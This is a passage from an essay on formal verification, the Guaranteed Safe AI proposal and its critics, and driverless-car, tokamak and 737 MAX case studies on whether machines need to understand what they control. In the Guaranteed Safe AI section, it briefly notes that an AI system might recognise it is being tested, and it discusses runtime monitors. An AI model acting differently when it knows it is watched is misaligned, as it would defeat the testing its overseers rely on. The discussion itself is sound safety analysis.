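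Many current tools calculate bounds and then split the problem where the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, a network adds two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on their sum is 2, which is too loose. If the tool splits the range at x = 0, one unit is always zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof is complete. In large networks, the number of splits can grow exponentially.

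An annual competition measures progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still called neural network verification an open problem, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, repeated this a year later. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks, which included these:

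| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | the drone settles into steady flight |
| Learned safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the certificate is valid |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | the advice obeys the rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | slight changes to an image don't change its label |
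| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel and all of them don't change the label |

Researchers, including the makers of some of the competing tools, proposed these tasks, and usually nobody knows the right answers in advance. The table therefore lists the tasks the tools attempted, and they may not have solved all of them. Even the largest network, VGG-16, is small by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

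The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how useful a proof is. A proof about VGG-16 might cover only changes to one pixel of one photograph, while a proof about ACAS Xu can cover every encounter within a range of distances, angles and speeds. A network can also pass a test of stability and still often be wrong, as the two vision transformers label only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. Engineers specify stability because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

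Most of these proofs concern a network's output and not what happens next. Kaulen and colleagues describe a tool that can also verify networks in a closed loop, such as one that has to keep a car at a safe distance over a period of time. But the competition tests the open-loop problem. A proof that ACAS Xu advises a left turn doesn't establish that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how quickly they turn.

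AI may reduce the work that verification takes. Ladner and colleagues report that the makers of the tool that came second in the 2026 competition created it in two months with Claude Code. A verifier can itself contain errors, though, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Outside a competition, the safest course is for the tool to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

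### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for extending proof to advanced AI comes from 17 researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify relying on AI in critical roles, since testers may miss serious failures and a system might recognise that it is in a test. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts:

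- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

The world model lets the specification refer to outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and not just to the system's outputs. Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally.

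Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by the safety it would provide. World models range from no model, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to causal models that experts have audited and models that provably follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read. The weakest part limits the overall guarantee, so a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody can interpret would establish only how the simulated world behaves.

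They expect world models to be imperfect and show how to allow for this. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a driving system acts ten times a second and its model is wrong at most once in a million steps. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the probability is at least 96 per cent. A guarantee of 96 per cent is far too low for a car, although the true probability may be much higher because not every error in the model leads to an accident. The value of ε usually comes from comparing the model's predictions with events, so proof also needs a long track record, but for the model instead of the machine.

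Progress since 2024 has been easier to see in the verifier than in the world model. Nora Ammann, one of the 17, defended the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She reported that AI systems' success rate on a benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Her examples of world models are more modest. One is a simulation that Google DeepMind used to train a table-tennis robot, with three extra springs representing the soft rubber of the bat. The evidence for the simulation is that the robot can win matches, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error.

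### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the programme promises far more than proof has ever delivered. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain faults in the code, but it didn't cover the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software. If half of Mars missions fail, as they have historically, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

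Dickson also thinks most of the dangers people worry about are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for machines that provably can't make dangerous DNA, but Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effect on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also says the biology such a proof would need is far beyond the state of the art.

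Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side, and she calls such a model a sound overapproximation. For example, if the braking rule uses 2 m/s², the proof holds for any road that gives at least that much grip. She suggests that to rule out a virus, researchers only need to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that current methods aren't good enough.

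This answers Dickson's demand for a complete simulation, but whether the shortcut is safe is a biological question. Dickson points out that DNA inserted directly into human cells could also cause harm, and a check for viral entry wouldn't catch that.

A safe approximation can also be too cautious to use. Suppose a car must be able to stop for anyone who might step into its path. With the brakes from the earlier example, it can go no faster than 5 m/s (18 km/h) when a person is 5 metres ahead. At 1 metre, the limit is 1.5 m/s, so on a busy street the car would move at walking pace. A comment under Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. Another comment asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology, which a very capable AI might exploit. Ammann herself considers the method unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to electrical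 grids and supply chains, which engineers understand well.

Some of the dispute comes from different ideas of what a guarantee is. Dickson takes the programme to promise a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Dickson says he would find rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable. A proven limit is a stronger claim than an estimate, and it requires every probability in the model to be correct or to err on the side of caution.

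Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with sensor readings and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. The commenter who doubts useful approximations likes this idea but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But the monitor may detect a problem too late. A car that has driven for an hour without braking has gathered little evidence about grip. On ice, the disagreement may appear only when the car brakes 40 metres from an obstacle, and the cautious controller can then only keep braking.

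Finally, Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. A wire might be in the wrong place, or someone might have changed the software. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that the right program is running, but a signature won't reveal physical wear, such as worn brake pads.

### The model and the world

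The philosophical version of this objection is much older. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a false alarm in 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers on duty doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not considered.

Smith argued that a proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, and that both the program and the specification rest on a model of the world. No proof can establish whether that model fits the world. Even if the designers had soundly proved that their program reported an attack whenever it received certain echoes, the station would still have reported an attack when the moon returned those echoes.

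James Fetzer extended the argument to the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm, as they can about numbers, because it is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show how a machine behaves. On his account, a proof about a running program holds only if the hardware works as described.

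Many current methods for verifying neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues describe cases very close to the limit of a specification in which a verifier and the running network can give different answers. The gap between model and world is clearer in their drone task, where the model of the drone's flight is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion. A proof that the controller keeps this network stable applies to a real drone only as far as the network, the equations and the drone agree.

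Smith and Fetzer are right that no proof can guarantee what happens in the world, but that doesn't make proof worse than the alternatives, since a track record supports a prediction only if conditions stay similar. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Anyone who reads the braking proof can see that it assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and ask whether that holds on ice. A prediction based on a million miles of summer driving would depend on the same assumption without stating it.

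The size of the gap also depends on what the machine controls. A software agent that manages a computer network works mostly with other software, which people designed to follow exact rules. A proof that it can't delete the backups needs far less physics than a proof that a car won't hit a cyclist. But the specification is still hard to write, because the network's owner may not be able to list everything the agent shouldn't do.

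### Sifakis and Harel on complexity

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking, one of the main methods of formal verification, so his doubts about its reach carry particular weight. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) conclude that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques. They don't think learning everything from data solves the problem either, since nobody can explain or rigorously validate the resulting system.

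Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid in which neural networks recognise objects and a model-based part makes the decisions. Unlike a thermostat or a lift, the autonomous machine needs an up-to-date model of its surroundings, including where nearby vehicles are and how they may move, which it uses to choose goals and plan actions. Their design therefore gives the machine itself a model of what it controls, which is close to what supporters of understanding ask for.

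Sifakis and Harel see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to judge the system as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification can be easier to write for a whole car than for its parts, since "don't collide" is clearer than any definition of a pedestrian. That is true, but the proof is harder for a whole car because it has to cover the cameras, the networks, the brakes and the other drivers together. Sifakis and Harel also expect engineers to rely less on proving a design correct in advance and more on runtime assurance. They don't consider present testing adequate either. Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have covered, but nobody has an equivalent measure for driving on a city street.

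*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020) uses a robot that only parks cars to show how easily a specification can omit a hazard. Customers could fairly ask whether the robot would notice a child left in the back seat or a dog under the car, and what it would do then. Engineers can add such hazards to the specification once they think of them, but Harel, Marron and Sifakis want assurance about dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. A proof gives that assurance only if the specification and the model are general enough to include those situations.

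### Where the understanding goes

Dalrymple and colleagues note that people only have to understand the program that checks the proof, which may be a few hundred lines long, and not the AI system or the proof itself. But they also want people to be able to understand and audit the world model, because the guarantee is worthless if the model is wrong. Proof thus replaces the need to understand the controller with a need to understand the model and the specification. What people must understand to assess them depends on the process.

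Formal proof may still reduce how much anyone needs to understand. An engineer who knows that a tyre always provides at least 2 m/s² of braking doesn't have to know how rubber grips a road. But she has to be sure that nothing will ever push the braking below that figure, and she can't establish this by listing the causes she has thought of, since there may be others. The unforeseen states raised in the argument for understanding are therefore also a reason to doubt the model used in the proof.

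Within the limits of the model used in its proof, a verified controller is a clear counterexample to the claim that people can justifiably rely on a machine only if it understands what it controls. The braking controller has no causal model, but people would be justified in relying on it on a test track that somebody keeps dry. The proof gives no reason to rely on the controller outside those limits.

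A machine that understood braking would face Smith's problem too, since its causal model could be wrong, but it could correct that model while driving. Suppose the controller treats the braking rate as a variable b, estimates it from the temperature and from small slips of the wheels, and starts braking at a distance of 0.5v + v²/(2b). If it estimates 2 m/s² on an icy morning, it starts braking at 110 metres. The earlier proof still works, with the weaker assumption that the estimate never exceeds the true rate. The controller now represents one causal relation, between grip and stopping distance, which an engineer included because they already knew that grip could change.

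## How driverless cars have met situations nobody foresaw

Driverless cars have met situations on public roads that their engineers had not planned for. The cars log what their sensors detect and what their software predicts, so investigators can often tell what information was missing. These incidents are therefore a fair test of the claim that a machine needs a causal model to stay reliable in unforeseen situations.

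### Two robots at an intersection

In November 2007, 11 driverless cars shared the streets of a former air base in California during the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. About four and a half hours in, MIT's car, Talos, turned across the front of Cornell's car, Skynet, and the two collided at walking pace. The two teams jointly reconstructed the crash from both cars' logs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

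Skynet's software matched some sensor readings to the wrong objects, recorded an obstacle in its lane that wasn't there, and braked hard. The false obstacle disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the software had marked the lane as blocked and started a fixed recovery routine. Skynet reversed one car length and tried again, first ignoring small obstacles and then ignoring the lane boundaries as well. The routine didn't allow a second reversal, so the car waited. Just as Talos was passing on the left, a slight change in the readings made the way ahead look clear, and Skynet moved off at 1.5 metres a second.

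The driverless car Talos had no category for cars in its software, which sorted everything into static and moving obstacles and predicted paths only for the moving ones. An object counted as moving only above 3 metres a second. The team had set this threshold high because new parts of a wall come into view as a car drives past, which can make the wall seem to move. Skynet, another driverless car, was travelling at half the threshold speed, so Talos classified it as a cluster of static objects and steered into the gap between it and the edge of the lane. Talos detected that the gap had closed about half a second before the impact, too late for it to stop.

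A human driver at the same event handled a similar problem better. Earlier in the race, Skynet had stopped in the oncoming lane. The driver, who was following another robot, mounted the kerb to get round Skynet in case it started moving, although there was enough room on the road. Talos's software could not allow for that possibility.

But a causal model of how cars behave helps only if the software can tell which objects are cars, and MIT had already had trouble with this. Until June 2007, Talos's software identified vehicles by size and position. On one run it briefly lost track of a waiting car, recorded it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and went out of turn. The team stopped classifying objects as vehicles because such errors disrupted every part of the software that relied on the classification. When engineers later ran a vehicle detector on the crash data, it found Skynet in only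 a fraction of the frames and also mistook trees for vehicles.

About 90 minutes earlier, Talos had collided with another slow-moving robot, Caroline, which it had also classified as static, so its record already contained a warning. A safety proof would probably have helped less than that record. Talos's software normally chose only paths on which it could come to a safe stop, the kind of property engineers can prove, but the stop was safe only if the obstacles it classified as static stayed where they were.

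Fletcher and colleagues suggest that cars could announce their intentions by radio, and that software should combine vehicle detection with tracking. They also suggest that avoiding a collision should take priority over staying in lane in an emergency, a change that requires no insight into other drivers. Talos had turned towards Skynet to enter its new lane at the correct angle.

### A pedestrian with no predicted path

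On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It gave most vehicles and bicycles a likely goal, such as continuing along their lane, and combined this with their earlier positions to predict a path. It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

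| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
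| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. By then the car could not avoid the woman within its braking limits, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before the crash.

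The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design made no provision for people who cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing. But it would probably have predicted the collision in time if it had just kept her earlier positions and extended the line through them. The car was 74 metres from her 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

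The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car was often enough, because it gave her time to walk clear. Such a system must detect a person and calculate that she is on a collision course, but it doesn't need to represent why anyone would cross there. If Volvo's simulation is right, this fairly simple system would have handled a situation in which Uber's much more elaborate model of traffic failed.

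It is also doubtful that nobody foresaw the situation. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A longer record would have contained more jaywalkers, but Uber already knew about them. A proof might have exposed the omission, but only if it had covered jaywalkers.

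Afterwards, Uber's engineers added crossing mid-block to the list of possible goals and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. They also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the engineers knew which crash they were simulating, the result is better evidence that they had fixed the fault than that the software would handle another unforeseen situation.

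New Electronics' *Momentary lapses of reason*, a magazine article written before the NTSB had finished its investigation, repeated a claim from anonymous sources that the software had treated the woman like a plastic bag in the wind. It also quoted Rich Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia project, as saying that AI has "an incredibly narrow understanding of the world". The NTSB's timeline is quite different from the plastic-bag story, but Caruana's remark fits both equally well, so a lack of understanding is too vague to be much use as an explanation of this crash. The loss of her earlier positions explains more, because it implies that the software would also mishandle other objects that are hard to classify, such as someone pushing a loaded cart, and engineers can see from it what to change.

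### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyze the crash, and Carrier Management (2024) reported Exponent's findings. The taxi's software detected the first collision, and the taxi slowed slightly just before it hit her. She fell, and most of her body dropped out of view of the laser sensor that detects objects. The left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped.

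The software then recorded the impact as a side collision, and the taxi began pulling over to the kerb, as Cruise had designed it to do for safety. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. The software also failed to detect that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

As with the Learjet, the recorded state of the vehicle was false, and the response would have been reasonable if it had been true. But the idea that the machine did not understand explains more here than in Tempe. The software had detected a person directly ahead and then an impact, after which it could no longer locate her. People who saw that sequence would suspect that she was under the car, because they know that people don't vanish when they fall out of sight. A model that included this fact could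 have kept the taxi still even if no engineer had listed this accident.

A rule could have done the same. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. The rule is simpler than a model of falling bodies, but it depends on the software classifying the crash correctly, which it had failed to do here.

A track record would have helped little, since a fleet might drive for many years without another accident of this kind. A proof that the taxi never pulls over into an obstacle it has detected would still have held while the taxi dragged someone its sensors no longer detected.

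The aftermath also showed that a record of millions of miles is good evidence only if the company fully reports what went wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise, in some early communications with regulators, disclosed only that the taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had dragged her. Cruise later published the findings of an outside law firm, which concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. The firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but had not pointed it out.

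### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat unlit signals as four-way stops, where everyone halts and then goes in turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a request for confirmation before it moved, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that the delays had added to congestion in some places.

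Such a system can fail suddenly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Waymo says the procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts, but that experience was a poor guide to a larger one, because a queue like this causes little trouble until requests exceed capacity.

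Waiting for confirmation is cautious for a single car, and engineers might have proved that no car would enter a junction without confirmation. But the hazard arose because many cars waited at once, and a proof about one car doesn't show that an ambulance can get down a street where several have stopped.

A human driver who meets three dark signals in a row infers that the power is out and expects the next one to be dark too. Waymo's fix is to send its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross at dark signals more decisively without having to make that inference themselves. This should help in the next power cut, but it may not if something else causes hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once.

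### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The software has features to stop a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes register that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

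This complicates the argument for understanding, because Talos lacked the ability to predict what others intend, and here a change to that ability caused the fault. Supporters of understanding could reply that the software's model of the situation was still too limited. Someone who knows the bus has stopped so that children can cross won't move just to let it leave. That seems right, but it means improving one part of a model can make a controller less safe if the rest does not improve with it.

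Waymo fixed the fault with a rule that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over making way for another vehicle. It installed the rule in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. This fault suits formal verification better than those in the other incidents, because the requirement fits in one sentence. A monitor like those in runtime assurance could also hold the car still while it detects flashing lights.

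Nothing in Waymo's safety record pointed to the fault. Its cars cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and its system had passed 100 million miles in July, as Government Technology reported, but those miles came before the faulty release. In one of the later violations, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so crash statistics would not have revealed it either.

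The new rule did not end the problem. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses before the December recall, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, so some of the others may have had different causes. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the total at 24 by January. Talk1370 reported that federal investigators later added a case from 25 March.

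NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows how a car can pass a school bus even when its software requests the relevant information. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

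A rule about buses with active signals doesn't help once the software has accepted a false report that the signals are inactive. Here the report came from a person, who presumably knew what a stop arm means. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so knowing why buses stop evidently doesn't guarantee that a driver will wait for them.

### Stopping and starting again

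When a machine can't interpret its situation, stopping is still the best general-purpose response, and it usually takes little understanding. Talos braked successfully when Caroline turned across its path earlier in the race. Uber's crash shows what can happen when a car is too slow to brake. After Uber removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph.

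In San Francisco in 2023 and in Austin, the cars stopped but then moved again when that was dangerous. Software can stop for a school bus just by detecting its lights, but to decide when to leave, it must register that the reason for stopping has passed, and so must represent that reason in some way. For a school bus, it can simply wait until the lights go out. After a collision with a person, there is no such signal, so someone has to look under the car before it moves.

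A machine could avoid the decision by remaining stopped until a person releases it. The power cut showed that this can cause problems when many cars do it at once, and the bus in Austin showed that the person may make the wrong decision. A safe stop therefore reduces how much the machine must understand, but some of that need returns when it has to start again.

### Driving systems that reason in words

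Most of these repairs added rules or data for the case that had just gone wrong. People who think a machine must understand what it controls can fairly object that such repairs always come after an accident. But accidents alone can't show how much this matters, because they leave out the surprises that cars without much understanding handled well, such as most of those 7,000 dark signals.

Some developers hope to prepare cars for rare situations by adding a language model that reasons about the scene in words before the car acts. Nvidia published one of the more direct tests of this approach in October 2025, using a system called Alpamayo-R1. Nvidia trained it on driving scenes with written explanations of what caused each decision. In difficult scenes, its planned paths were up to 12 per cent more accurate than those of a version that produced only a path, and in simulation it had fewer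 close encounters with other road users.

This is some evidence that reasoning helps, but an improvement in planned paths doesn't necessarily reduce crashes by the same amount. Accuracy here means closeness to the path a human driver took, so somebody had already driven through and recorded every scene. The written reasoning may also differ from what the car does. Further training made the two 37 per cent more consistent, so they had often disagreed before.

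A more informative test would be to replay the logs of real failures, starting a few seconds before the original software went wrong, on two versions of the system, one that reasons and one that doesn't. If only the version that reasons kept the car still while a woman was underneath it, and engineers had not trained it on that accident, that would be much stronger evidence that a causal model makes the difference.

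## Whether it is enough that people understand the process

A driverless car can obey a rule about school buses without knowing why buses stop, because the person who wrote the rule knew. Many engineers would apply the same reasoning to other machines and leave the understanding to people, who could be designers, operators or assessors. Designers need their knowledge long before a failure, when they build it into the controller. Operators watch the machine and need theirs during a failure, when they take over. Assessors need theirs when the machine is about to enter service, to decide whether anyone should use it.

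### A plasma controller trained in simulation

Nuclear fusion offers a good case for relying on designers. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets hold plasma, an electrically charged gas that can be hotter than the sun. Researchers stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat better, but stretching also makes it unstable, so any drift up or down speeds up. In one experiment on the TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, the drift had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate, a one-millimetre displacement would grow to ten centimetres in just over 3 milliseconds, long before a person could react.

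Engineers usually control the plasma in a tokamak with several PID controllers and a program that works out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, and they have to redo much of the design for each new shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced the controllers and the program with one neural network (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). It takes measurements from 34 wire loops, 38 magnetic probes and the currents in the coils, and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

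In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. This network trained in a simulator that calculates the currents in the coils and vessel and balances the magnetic force on the plasma against its pressure. About 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days.

The designers' understanding went into much more than the equations. They chose the score, which rewarded the right shape, position and current. They varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from run to run, within ranges taken from experiments, and hid the values from the network so that it had to learn to work across the whole range. They knew where the simulator represented the plasma badly, so they used penalties to steer the network away from those regions and ended runs that entered them. They also knew that the real power supplies could stick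 at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so they marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the network learned to raise the voltage at the changeover.

The finished network ran on the TCV without further adjustment. In a basic test, it had to stretch the plasma, move it and change its current. Its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, within the acceptable limits of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

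The network may have picked up some understanding. When the designers asked it only to keep the position and current steady, it made the plasma rounder, which removes the vertical instability. But nobody had to establish what the network understood before switching it on. The designers based their trust in it on the physics in the simulator, their knowledge of the simulator's flaws, and the trials.

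### What happened on other tokamaks

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tried the method on a larger American machine. Their controllers worked from the first discharge, but the early ones had trained in a simulator with a simplified treatment of heating. When the plasma received more heating than in the training case, the network kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The researchers traced this to the higher pressure and to coil currents that were 15 per cent lower in total. They changed how the simulator handled temperature and density, and the next controllers kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target. The researchers could identify the change needed, which the network could not have done, because they knew how pressure affects a plasma's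 boundary.

Xing, Ma and colleagues let a learned controller take over in more than ten discharges on the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). In the seven discharges they analysed as representative, it typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target, about as well as the existing PID controller, with less work for the coils. They had added a simple integrator, like the one in a PID controller, to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine.

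*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks for which researchers had developed learned magnetic control by October 2026. The paper's own controller, which has run only in simulation, had to build up a small plasma and bring it into a more demanding shape. It formed that shape in 86 per cent of 1,024 test scenarios and still held it at the end of the run in 58 per cent. Most failures came at high currents, which the designers suspect the tokamak could not reach anyway with that form of heating. Mapping where a controller succeeds and fails is valuable because it gives people an operating domain to enforce.

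Learned control is still far from routine. Xing and colleagues report that most tokamaks use PID or something close to it for vertical control. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to explore learned control with Google DeepMind on its new machine, SPARC, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). But Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (August 2026) still described SPARC's main demonstration as yet to come. The results so far come from research machines that run in short pulses, where a failure is far more likely to damage equipment than to hurt the public. These results justify relying on the designers' understanding at those stakes, but a commercial power plant would need more evidence.

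### The assumptions behind the 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers also understood their process well. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The causal reasoning was correct, since lowering the nose does prevent a stall.

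The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept forcing the nose down, and the crew corrected it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

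The first design of MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if a second measurement, the load on the aircraft, was also high. Boeing later extended the function to slower flight, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second condition. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots' last correction. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and height readings disagreed. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

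So the designers had a good model of the wing but a poor one of how a crew deals with several alarms at once. The crew was easy to overlook as part of the process because the designers were also counting on it as their safeguard.

The repaired MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. None of these simple changes requires MCAS to understand flight, so the accidents are weak evidence that it should have. A controller with a broader model might have inferred that the aircraft was nowhere near a stall from the second sensor, the speed and the attitude. But a two-line comparison of the sensors would have done nearly as well, if the designers had thought it necessary. Their understanding had stopped developing when the aircraft entered service, and MCAS had no way to detect an error in an assumption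 they had not questioned.

### Operators who seldom operate

Boeing relied on the crew to catch a designer's mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this is hard for people. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

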